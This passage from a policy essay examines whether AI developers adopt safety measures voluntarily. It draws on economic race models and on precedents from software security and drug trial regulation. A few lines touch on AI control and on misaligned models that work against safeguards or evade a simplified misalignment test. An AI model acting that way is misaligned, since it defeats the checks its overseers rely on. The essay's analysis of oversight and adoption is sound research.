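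An exception is a company that cares little about safety. It may already have pushed performance as far as is practical, so it can't convert a safety gain into more performance, and the gain lowers the risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful where companies are not safety-conscious. Those companies also have the least reason to adopt the improvements, which is a problem for anyone who relies on voluntary adoption.

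Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put a related model into equations. A company divides its computing power between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s:

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

p is performance, and a company's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. s is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β measure how quickly their returns diminish. θ represents the safety tax by setting how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

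If a company doubles both kinds of spending, the odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, a θ of 2 makes that factor 0.71, so the company becomes more dangerous despite doubling its safety spending. With a θ of 0.5, the factor is 1.19. Between identical companies, cheaper computing power therefore lowers safety whenever θ exceeds α/β. Nobody has a good measurement of θ, the number that matters most here.

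Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates how large risk compensation could be by modelling three companies racing through the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists. The model starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario rather than estimated from data. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies didn't change their behaviour, the risk would fall to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain, so on these assumptions most of the benefit of better safety research remains.

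Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the kind of safety research also matters. Their firms face no risk while the leading AI stays within a safe limit, which safety work raises at a steady rate. Beyond the limit, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment. The firms race if that danger is low, the leader waits for the limit to catch up if it is high, and either pattern can sustain itself in between. Raising the limit faster favours restraint, presumably because staying within it then slows growth less. So research that extends what developers can safely build should encourage patience, while research that only makes overshooting less dangerous may encourage them to overshoot. Even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race in this model.

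### A better technique or a larger budget

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. Sometimes they give up nothing. Models that reason in writing, for example, perform better and are also easier to oversee. Redwood Research distinguishes such improvements from an increase in the developer's safety budget, which is how much usefulness the developer will sacrifice for safety. In the $100 million example, the developer would adopt a better technique that removes the same point of risk for $40 million, or would pay the full $100 million if its safety budget were large enough.

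Whether persuasion or a faster check helps depends on the developer. A developer that shares the researcher's aims but has a dangerous competitor close behind already weighs the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe against the risk that the competitor's does. Suppose a month of extra checking lowers its own risk by two percentage points and raises the competitor's by one, while a second month would lower its own by one point and raise the competitor's by one and a half. The developer checks for one month and stops. If outsiders persuaded it to check for the second month, the total risk would rise by half a point. But if someone found a way to do the second month's work in two weeks, the developer would use it without any persuasion.

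Redwood Research concludes from this case that anything that makes such a developer more capable, even capability research, gives it more room to spend on safety. The effect is weaker in practice because advances leak to competitors through products, new hires and hacking.

A developer that cares less about the danger might stop after a week, in which case a larger budget is clearly good. If the disagreement is about facts, evidence of the danger may be enough to change its mind. Otherwise, people need leverage over the developer. Valuable employees who might resign can win concessions up to some total cost, and since they work there, they can ask for the measures that remove the most risk for that cost. Better techniques also help these employees, because they get more safety for the same concession.

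The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs, such as regulators, the public or badly informed staff. The company then does whatever satisfies them most cheaply, which may have little to do with reducing risk. Redwood Research thinks such cases may well be more important than direct bargaining. A technique's chances of adoption then depend partly on how easily outsiders can understand the request and verify compliance, so it isn't enough for a researcher to show that the technique is cheap. Redwood Research says it is interested in AI control, which means safeguards meant to hold even if an AI model is working against them, partly because outsiders can test those safeguards more robustly than they can test alignment.

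### Whose adoption counts

One company's check may make a large difference to the total risk or almost none. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied shared goods that people provide voluntarily. The amount available to everyone equals the smallest individual contribution in a weakest-link case, such as a chain in which each person is responsible for one link, and the largest in a best-shot case.

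Safeguards against biological weapons are close to a weakest-link case. If five developers have models that could help someone start a pandemic, a terrorist needs only the one whose safeguards fail. Inventing a test for hidden misalignment is closer to a best-shot case, since one successful team can publish it for everyone to use.

Hirshleifer showed that voluntary effort falls short by less in weakest-link cases and by more in best-shot cases. In a weakest-link case, nobody can rely on others to make up for their own low effort, whereas in a best-shot case everyone can wait for someone else to make the discovery. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed the pattern in experiments. The weakest-link result is encouraging for safeguards only if every developer wants the shared good. A developer that doesn't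 care about pandemics sets a low minimum, and in a strict weakest-link case the others then gain nothing by exceeding it.

Most AI risks are probably less strict than that. Jensen and colleagues' main version gives each developer its own independent chance of causing a disaster, so every improvement reduces the total risk. Suppose four careful developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a careless developer has a 20% chance. The total risk is about 26%. If the four careful developers adopt a check that halves their risk, the total falls to 23%. If only the careless one adopts it, the total falls to 17%.

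Voluntary adoption tends to produce the 23%. It also affects the inventor of the misalignment test, because one team can discover the test for everybody, but each developer has to run it.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a check is worth most at whichever company is going to finish first. Helping a careful company win may therefore improve safety, depending on how much more careful it is than its competitors. Jensen and colleagues call a company careful if it believes safety is expensive to achieve. They find that subsidizing a much more careful company usually improves overall safety more than giving the same subsidy to its competitors. When the company is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes everyone less safe.

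### When only careful companies slow down

These models help assess the earlier argument that safety research can raise the risk because only careful developers use it, which slows them down and lets a careless developer finish first.

The argument assumes that a developer's lead will grow, because a more capable developer attracts more investment and has better AI to help with its research. This is plausible, but leaks between companies help competitors catch up, and the leading companies have so far stayed close together despite their different attitudes to safety.

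The argument also assumes that caution slows a developer down, which is its most doubtful premise. Some methods add no burden, and cautious customers may reward a careful company, though customers may also punish one. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Even real sacrifices may delay a company less than expected. In Gan's model, a company that halves its capability research reaches a goal 18 months away about four months late, because its computing power keeps growing in the meantime. If its two rivals don't change speed, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to about 27%.

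The argument depends on how much more dangerous careless developers are than careful ones. Suppose two developers are equally likely to finish first, and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The careful one would cause it 10% of the time and the careless one 30%, so the overall risk is 20%. New safety research halves the careful developer's risk to 5% but slows that developer down. If its chance of winning falls to 40%, the overall risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%, which is still 20%. The research therefore lowers the overall risk only if the careful developer's chance of winning stays above 40%. If instead each developer can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins, the research lowers the risk from 37% to 33.5%, and the lost lead matters much less.

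Uneven adoption is the easiest premise to accept, since the careless developer in the $100 million example skips the check for ordinary financial reasons. But the argument also assumes that careless developers carry on as before when a careful one slows down, and several of the models suggest otherwise. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down too if a company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, when one of three companies all but stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Under a rule that binds all three, the risk is much lower, at 6%. Part of the drop to 57% comes from Gan's assumption that every company adds its own share of the danger, so a company that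 slows down removes some of it.

In Gan's model, rivals instead speed up in response to a small amount of restraint if the commercial prize is small compared with the other value each company has at stake. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, models competing states. When the competitors are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leader that slows down to be careful makes catching up easier, and so can make it more likely that the other state uses the technology.

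The argument is therefore strongest against a burdensome check that only a careful front-runner would run, in a close race where a single winner determines the outcome. It is much weaker against safety research in general, because research that shortens a check or shows how to repair a fault reduces the delay the argument relies on.

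## What happened in software security when safe practice was optional?

Software security provides evidence of how often companies take precautions that mostly benefit other people. For decades, companies and individuals could choose whether to fix flaws, encrypt traffic and protect accounts, and several organisations have measured how often they did. Most of those organisations reported on their own programmes, so their figures probably over-represent successes.

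### The same bug reports, ignored and then acted on

Programmers at Facebook changed their response to a bug-finding tool almost completely when the company changed how it delivered the results. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes Infer, a tool that looks for bugs by examining code without running it. At first, Infer ran every night on all the code of Facebook's Android app and produced a list of problems. Infer's team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none. The team thought fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, so inaccuracy was probably not the main reason.

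The team then set Infer to run whenever a programmer submitted a change for code review, in which colleagues check new code before it is added to the codebase. Its findings appeared as comments in the tool the reviewers already used. Programmers fixed more than 70% of them, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

This surprised the researchers but not Facebook's programmers. They explained that a programmer who gets a report about old code has to drop one problem and recall another, which may have nothing to do with their current work. Whoever wrote the faulty code may have left the company. During code review, the programmer already has the code in mind and has usually just written the faulty part. Reporting faults during review works only if the tool is quick. Infer is meant to finish in 15 to 20 minutes, because comments that take an hour or more can arrive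 too late for the review.

This was not a controlled experiment, and 20 to 30 problems is a small sample. The bugs also differed, because in code review Infer normally reports only problems that the new change would introduce, while the nightly list covered the whole app, including code that had been in use for some time. Fixing a line before release is easier than reopening finished work, which may explain some of the jump but is also a reason to prefer reporting bugs in code review.

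When the nightly list failed, Facebook had already integrated the tool and was running it properly, but developers weren't acting on the results. The team fixed this without making the analysis more accurate. A safety test on a finished AI model is rather like the nightly list, since the people who could fix a problem may have moved on to the next model. Bowman's plan to audit a model at several points during fine-tuning is closer to code review.

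Facebook looks for security faults with a second tool, Zoncolan, which alerts a security engineer on duty. The engineer can then raise the problem with the programmer. Staff acted on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and it detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs. Facebook tolerates more false alarms for security faults than for ordinary bugs because a missed security fault can do much more damage. Tolerating more false alarms also seems sensible for AI audits, where a missed fault can do far more harm than a false alarm.

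The researchers also gave up some rigour to get one of their analyses used. They were working on a way to prove that code was free of data races, errors in which two parts of a program use the same piece of memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. They expected to launch it in about a year, but engineers who were about to rebuild part of the Android app to do several things at once heard about the work and needed help sooner. So the researchers dropped the goal of proof and quickly built a version that gave engineers reports they could act on, accepting that it would miss some bugs. That was a good trade for an app that crashes now and then, but it would be a worse one for a test of hidden misalignment, because a simplified test may miss the very model that is trying to evade it.

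### Encryption became free, then hard to avoid

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody in between can read or alter it. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a digital document in which a recognised authority vouches for the site's identity. Website owners used to have to buy certificates, then install and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a project of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, began issuing free certificates in September 2015, with software to install and renew them automatically.

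According to ISRG (2025), Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018. Squarespace and Shopify, which host other people's websites and shops, provided much of the help in reaching that rate by building Let's Encrypt into their services. Many of their customers presumably got encryption without thinking about it.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of page visits in Google's Chrome browser rose from about 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. ISRG uses figures from the Firefox browser, which show a rise from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years, and close to 95% in the United States. In its annual letter, ISRG puts the starting share at 39%. The size of the rise varies with the source and the period measured, but all of these figures show a large one.

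Browser makers were meanwhile putting pressure on sites that didn't use encryption. Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not Secure", which gave website owners a reason to worry about what visitors would think. Since the free certificates and the warnings arrived within a few years of each other, these figures don't show how much each contributed. ISRG itself says it can't claim all the credit.

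After about 2020 the rise nearly stopped. Some of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as home routers and company intranets, for which certificates are still hard to get. Leaving those out raises the encrypted share on Linux computers from 84% to nearly 97%. But Thompson and colleagues also contacted companies responsible for many of the remaining unencrypted visits, and found that many of them had never given switching any attention, though it wasn't especially hard. A lot of these sites used an unencrypted connection only to redirect visitors to an encrypted page, so no warning label ever appeared, even though that brief connection is enough for an attacker to exploit.

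Since 2022, Chrome users had been able to turn on a setting that makes the browser ask their permission before opening an unencrypted site. In October 2026 Google finished turning it on by default for everyone, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) report in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. The old label was easy to overlook and appeared only after the visitor's data was exposed.

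Google could show such a strong warning only because encryption had become cheap and most sites had already switched to it. In a trial before the change, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. In 2015, when more than half of all page visits were unencrypted, people would probably have learned to click through the warnings or changed browser.

### Better tools, but few signed domains

DNSSEC protects an earlier step in the same visit. When someone enters a web address, the domain name system looks up the numerical address of the right computer, and an attacker who forges the answer can send the visitor somewhere else. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a forged answer can't pass as genuine. It does little unless domain owners, or the companies that manage domains for them, add the signatures and internet providers check them.

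After 20 years, DNSSEC checking had reached 36% and signing 7% in 2025, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Setting up DNSSEC has traditionally taken several manual steps, sometimes with more than one company, and a mistake can take a domain offline. The tools have become much better but growth has stayed slow, so the effort can't be the whole explanation.

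Domain owners also seem to leave their domains unsigned partly because signing brings them no visible reward. Frederic Cambus, who maintains a public set of DNSSEC statistics, cites both complexity and the lack of any direct benefit. Browsers warn visitors about unencrypted pages but not about unsigned domains, so a signed domain and an unsigned one look the same until somebody attacks.

Signing spread much further where somebody paid for it. In September 2023, APNIC (2023) reported that 4.3% of .com domains were signed, compared with about 60% of Dutch (.nl) domains. The Dutch registry, SIDN, charges registrars (the companies that sell domains) lower fees for signed domains. In *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, SIDN credits such discounts for signing rates above 50% in the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and the Czech Republic. But SIDN is describing its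 own policy, and several of these registries also helped develop DNSSEC or its software, so the discounts may not fully explain the high rates.

Norway's scheme shows that getting domains signed can take little money. The registry offered registrars 10% off the fee for a domain that stayed signed for a whole year, paid for a two-day training course, and made clear that registrars could sign domains without asking the owners first. A large share of Norwegian domains were signed within a few months. In September 2018, ten registrars accounted for 98.4% of the signed domains, so a few companies had made the choice for nearly all of those domains' owners. This is encouraging for AI, which also has only a few leading developers, as long as those developers have a reason to choose well.

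Signing stayed at about the same level after the Norwegian discounts ended in 2017. This may be because signing mostly needs to be set up only once. A three-week test of every new AI model would cost as much the tenth time as the first, so a temporary subsidy might achieve much less.

When the registrar TransIP switched on DNSSEC to earn the Dutch discount, signing also rose in .com and .eu, presumably because using one system for all its domains was simpler than running two. An AI developer might similarly find it easier to test every model than to test only those it sells in a country that rewards testing.

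Even successful adoption can stall or reverse. SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security* reports that by late 2022, the signed share of Dutch domains had been growing by only 1 or 2 percentage points a year for four years, and that SIDN was scaling back the discount. Some internet providers have stopped checking signatures, and APNIC (2025) suggests that the case for checking is unclear to some of them.

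Several national registries, including the Swiss and Swedish ones, have automated the step that used to cause much of the trouble, as Let's Encrypt did for certificates. But .com, which holds 42% of the world's domains, can't do the same without permission from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. Engineers have published guidelines to help ICANN decide. If it approves, signing domains may become easy for a large part of the internet, though owners will still gain little from it.

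### Two-step login

Two-step login requires something besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Most people who had to turn it on themselves did not. On Twitter, now X, the share of active users with two-step login rose from 2.5% to 2.6% in the second half of 2021, according to X's *Account Security*. Programmers were more likely to use it, but most still did not. In May 2022, GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* reported that it was used by about 16.5% of active users on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and 6.44% of users on npm, a library of reusable code. An attacker who takes over a programmer's account can slip malicious code into software that thousands of other people use, so much of the benefit of protecting the account goes to those people.

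In 2021, Google stopped waiting for users to turn on two-step verification (2SV) and began enrolling them automatically. Kim (2022) reports in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had enrolled more than 150 million people by February 2022, and that the number of hijacked accounts in that group fell by half. Kim gives no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed. In November 2024, Google Cloud (2024) reported that 70% of Google users had some form of multi-step login.

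Microsoft used a similar default for business customers who had not set up their own protections. Their administrators could accept it immediately, postpone it for up to 14 days, or explicitly refuse it. Microsoft had already required second factors for its consumer accounts and added extra checks on suspicious logins. It credits the extra checks with a sixfold fall in the hijacking rate between 2014 and 2019.

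GitHub made two-step login compulsory instead. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the code contributors who received the requirement in 2023 complied. Among all active contributors, including those GitHub had not yet told to enrol, use rose by 54%. Starting from 16.5%, a rise of that size would bring use to only about 25%, although this comparison is rough because GitHub may have counted the groups differently. The 95% figure measures how people respond to a requirement and is little help in estimating how much of the site was protected.

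GitHub worked hard to make the requirement bearable. It redesigned the enrolment process, and requests for help with two-step login fell by a third even as more people used it. Twenty-eight days after setup, GitHub asked people to confirm that their second step still worked, which let a quarter of users fix a mistake or replace a lost method before they were locked out. Without that check, many people would have counted as adopters even though their login was about to fail.

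### Deadlines, pledges and laws

A software company is harder to pressure than an account holder, but outsiders can find its flaws and threaten to publish them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that companies release patches sooner once a flaw is public. However, publication also helps attackers until the patch arrives. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, therefore tells the company privately and sets a deadline, normally 90 days, after which it will usually publish. This gives the company a reason to patch quickly, and publication exposes customers only if the company misses the deadline.

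This depends on outsiders being able to find the flaw. Anyone can buy a phone or download a browser and attack it for as long as they like. But outsiders can examine an AI model before release only if its developer gives them access, and even after release most outsiders can't look inside the leading companies' models.

Browser makers can enforce deadlines more strongly because they control whether visitors reach a site at all. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave certificate authorities and website owners until 15 March 2027 to stop relying on one common type of authority key. After that date, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate still depends on such a key. Owners can avoid the warning by getting a new certificate from an authority that uses a different type of key. It is too early to know how many will miss the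 deadline.

Governments have tried both voluntary pledges and legal requirements. In May 2024 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched the Secure by Design pledge. Signatories promised measurable progress within a year towards seven goals, such as wider use of two-step login and fewer default passwords. Dozens of software makers signed at the launch and many more joined later. The pledge has no penalties and lets each company decide how to demonstrate its progress.

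Microsoft was among the first to sign the pledge. In October 2024, Microsoft reports, it made multi-step login compulsory for three of the websites that administrators use to manage its business services, and it has since extended the requirement to all Azure users. These changes are more than many voluntary promises lead to, but they are weak evidence that the pledge worked, because Microsoft had been imposing stronger logins on consumers for years and its subsidiary GitHub announced its own requirement two years before the pledge existed. Companies can most easily promise what they already intend to do, so a long list of signatories doesn't show how much the pledge changed their behaviour.

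The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition of selling software and connected devices in the EU. Manufacturers must design products securely, ship them with secure default settings and provide security updates. Authorities can fine a company that doesn't comply or order it to withdraw the product. The act also covers companies that would never have signed a pledge, and those companies probably have the worst security. As adopted in 2024, the act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting from September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from December 2027. There is no record yet of how well companies comply, so the act isn't yet evidence that legal duties work better than pledges.

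### Why AI developers may behave differently

In all the successful cases, the precaution took little effort to adopt, but the slow spread of DNSSEC suggests that low effort wasn't enough. Somebody also had to turn the precaution on for people who would never have asked for it, make its absence visible, pay for it or set a deadline. Several of these usually happened together. GitHub, for instance, made two-step login easier and compulsory at the same time, so its figures can't show how much the requirement would have achieved without the redesign.

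In most of these cases, the people who had to adopt the precaution were not the ones who decided on it. Google decided for its account holders, browser makers pressured websites, and registrars signed domains for their owners. A leading AI developer is in Google's position. It can set defaults for its customers and engineers, but no company has the power over its release decisions that Chrome has over a website. The success of defaults is therefore encouraging for safety measures that a developer's management already wants its staff to use, but has much less bearing on whether management will want them.

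The repairs were also small. A programmer who responds to Infer changes some code, and a website owner replaces a certificate. Even the largest changes could be made piece by piece. Security specialists had long recommended memory-safe programming languages, which prevent a common and dangerous class of error, but rewriting an existing system in one is very expensive. Google's Android team mostly left the old code alone and wrote a growing share of its new code in these languages. Memory errors have since fallen from a majority of Android's vulnerabilities to a small minority. An AI developer can't replace the suspect part of a model this way, because nobody knows how to find it reliably.

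Very few security fixes require a company to cancel a product. Drug regulation is closer to AI on this point, since a failed trial can end a medicine that took years to develop. Facebook's programmers fixed 70% of the bugs they saw in code review, but that figure is far too optimistic as an estimate of the chance that a developer will hold back its best model after a bad test.

Software companies also learn quickly when their precautions fail, because attackers keep trying. Google, for example, could count hijacked accounts before and after it changed the default. AI developers get similar feedback about misuse, since people try to get around their models' safeguards every day, so the history of software security may be a reasonable guide for those safeguards. Developers might get no such feedback about hidden misalignment until it does serious harm. Until then, a company that had never tested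 for it could have the same clean record as one whose models were aligned.

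## What happened in pharmaceuticals before and after safety studies were required?

Unlike most software companies, a drug company can lose a whole product to a bad study result. American drug law has also changed several times, so we can compare what companies did when studies were voluntary, when they were rewarded, when they were legally required and when that requirement was enforced.

### Drugs sold before companies had to prove they worked

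In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Companies did not generally have to show that the drug worked. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes an exception for deadly conditions that already had an effective treatment, because giving a patient a worthless drug instead would be unsafe. A company's application to sell a drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened.

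In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that other companies marketed in dozens of countries. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was thin, despite intense pressure from the company. By late 1961 foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Global Health NOW reports that the company then withdrew its application. In October 1962 Congress passed a law that required evidence of effectiveness as well as safety, from adequate and well-controlled studies. The law also ended automatic approval, so a new drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not acted.

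The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide did not protect everyone. Merrell had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 American patients without the FDA's knowledge, and the FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects. A check before an AI model's public release would have a similar gap, because the developer can use the model inside the company for months beforehand.

The 1962 law also required FDA to review the drugs it had approved for safety alone, a process called the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI). Between 1966 and 1969, thirty panels of six experts assessed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They found 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed, and rated 40% of the uses as less than effective. FDA then examined further data and, where necessary, designed new trials. It eventually judged about a third of the drugs approved between 1938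 and 1962 ineffective.

These figures don't show that companies knowingly sold useless drugs. The panels could rate a drug somewhere between effective and ineffective, so some claims probably failed because nobody had collected good evidence. But companies had had 24 years to collect it, and good results would have helped them sell their drugs. According to FDA, many companies set up rigorous research programmes, including controlled trials, for the first time after the 1962 law. FDA wrote this while celebrating its own law, and controlled trials were becoming more common in medicine anyway, so the law was probably only part of the reason.

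The review of old drugs was also slow. The FDA had completed 98% of it by 1984, 22 years after the law passed, following many hearings and court cases. The law demanded the same kind of proof for new and old drugs, but the maker of a new drug earned nothing from it until it produced the evidence, while the maker of an old one could keep selling during the dispute.

Requiring proof before sale makes patients wait longer for drugs that work. Critics argued for two decades that the law made Americans get new drugs later than people in other countries. The dispute faded after 1992, when companies began paying fees towards the FDA's reviews and the FDA committed to targets for completing them.

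### Registering trials and reporting their results

A trial can't inform physicians if nobody reports the results. Public registries help expose missing results, because researchers record a trial when it starts and others can later check whether its results were reported. The largest is the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, noted that compliance was incomplete even where local law required registration.

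In the same year, a group of leading medical journals stopped accepting trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients (*Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*). The rule needed no legislation because researchers want to publish in these journals and editors can reject their papers. Registrations rose sharply around the deadline, but *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that, of 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, researchers had registered only 64% in advance. Researchers could still avoid the rule by publishing in a journal that didn't apply it, or by not publishing at all.

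The journals required researchers to register trials, which is much easier than reporting results. Only 46% of the Californian trials had summary results in the registry, although researchers had reported results from 81% somewhere within five years, including in articles and on conference posters.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 went further by requiring a trial's sponsor, the organisation in charge of the trial, to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most of the more than 500,000 studies in the registry fall outside the law's scope, including the earliest drug trials and studies that only observe patients.

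The law covers only some trials, so researchers can compare those with the rest. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* did this for one class of diabetes drug. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials the law covered (89%) and for 177 of the 687 other trials that were far enough along (26%). The paper gives 22% for the second group because it divides by all 811 trials, including those the law covered. The law probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the trials it covers tend to be later ones, on products intended for sale in the United States.

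Voluntary posting can be much rarer than 26%. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of the universities' completed trials had no results in the American registry. Only four of those trials broke American law, and neither British nor European law required the universities to post results for the rest. Some of the missing results had presumably appeared in journals, so the universities weren't necessarily hiding them.

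The best evidence on the legal duty to report trial results comes from *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020). For its first ten years, the law was so unclear that people disagreed about which trials it covered. A regulation settled this in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. By September 2019, the deadline had passed for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of them, including 40.9% that were reported on time. The on-time share had stopped improving in July 2018.

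Sponsors submitted many more results as the deadline approached, and the median trial reported after 424 days, only 59 days late. This suggests that a duty without penalties can get people to plan for a task, though more than half of them will still miss the deadline.

Reporting seems to have improved since then. FDA estimated in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results in the registry. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5% in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*. So sponsors have now reported about 70% to 79% of trials, compared with 64% in 2019. These counts use different methods, and part of the rise may reflect late results, since a trial whose results arrive three years late no longer counts as missing.

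Europe has had much the same experience. A European Union law in force since 2022 also gives sponsors a year to report. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, an early count by Bruckner, found that of the first 234 trials to come due, 116 had reported on time, 20 had reported late and 98 had published nothing of substance. Some sponsors had uploaded documents without real results, and 47 of these documents lacked data on a main outcome, the number of participants, or both. Regulators had apparently never checked what the files contained.

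Those documents are a crude version of the paper safety that Feakins and colleagues fear in AI. If an AI developer only had to publish a safety report before each release, it could meet the requirement with a report that contained almost no useful information, unless somebody competent read it.

### Eight notices and no fines

FDA can fine sponsors who don't report. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors regarding unpublished clinical trial* puts the maximum fine in 2026 at $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million a year for a single trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any. When they asked FDA why, an official replied that the agency's goal was "voluntary compliance" without legal action.

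By April 2026, FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). In July, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page showed no penalty against any of the eight recipients of formal notices. Campaigners had petitioned FDA to start issuing fines. FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October, it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

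A fine could therefore cost a sponsor millions of dollars, but on the record so far the chance of one is close to zero.

FDA does have a practical reason for its restraint. The law is so complicated that staff have to go through each trial's files to establish whether it applies, which TranspariMED considers a key barrier to enforcement. In March 2026 FDA tried something simpler and sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose results seemed to be missing. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expects this to bring in hundreds of results, because similar reminders have worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania would rather FDA imposed fines. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that compliance among 39 sponsors rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, after a smaller campaign by outsiders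 had pressed them to improve.

European regulators are also relying mostly on reminders. *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network to letter from Health Action* (2026), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), promises email notifications, better guidance and closer monitoring, and mentions that member states are considering further measures. National regulators can impose penalties, but they share responsibility for compliance with the European Commission and EMA, so each can easily wait for the others to act.

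How much reminders help depends on why results go missing, because they work on people who forgot to report but do little about people who are hiding results. Marty Makary, who headed FDA when it sent the messages, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about whose job it is. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists.

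The data from DeVito and colleagues mostly support the lawyers. American government bodies, which have no share price to protect, had the worst record, reporting 31.4% of their trials on time. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. Sponsors with many registered trials had nearly twelve times the odds of those with the fewest, presumably because they employ people to handle the paperwork. However, an overdue trial was more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored it, which fits Makary's accusation in at least some cases.

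A leading AI developer is a large organisation with lawyers and compliance staff, so it shouldn't often miss a safety duty through disorganisation. If it does miss one, the failure is more likely to be deliberate than it would be at a small university department.

### Studies after approval

Companies do not neglect every duty that comes after a sale. According to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026), a news report on research in *JAMA Network Open*, companies had completed the studies they owed FDA after approval for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had such studies, and had published the great majority of the results. Some of these studies are legal requirements, and others are commitments that companies made voluntarily.

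This is a much better record than the one for posting results, though it covers both required studies and ones companies only promised. It doesn't show whether companies finished on time, which matters because patients are taking the drug in the meantime. Still, it counts against the simple view that duties after sale are weak. One likely reason for the better record is that FDA knows which company owes which study, and that company will need FDA's approval for its next drug, whereas a university researcher who is late posting one trial's results may never deal with FDA again.

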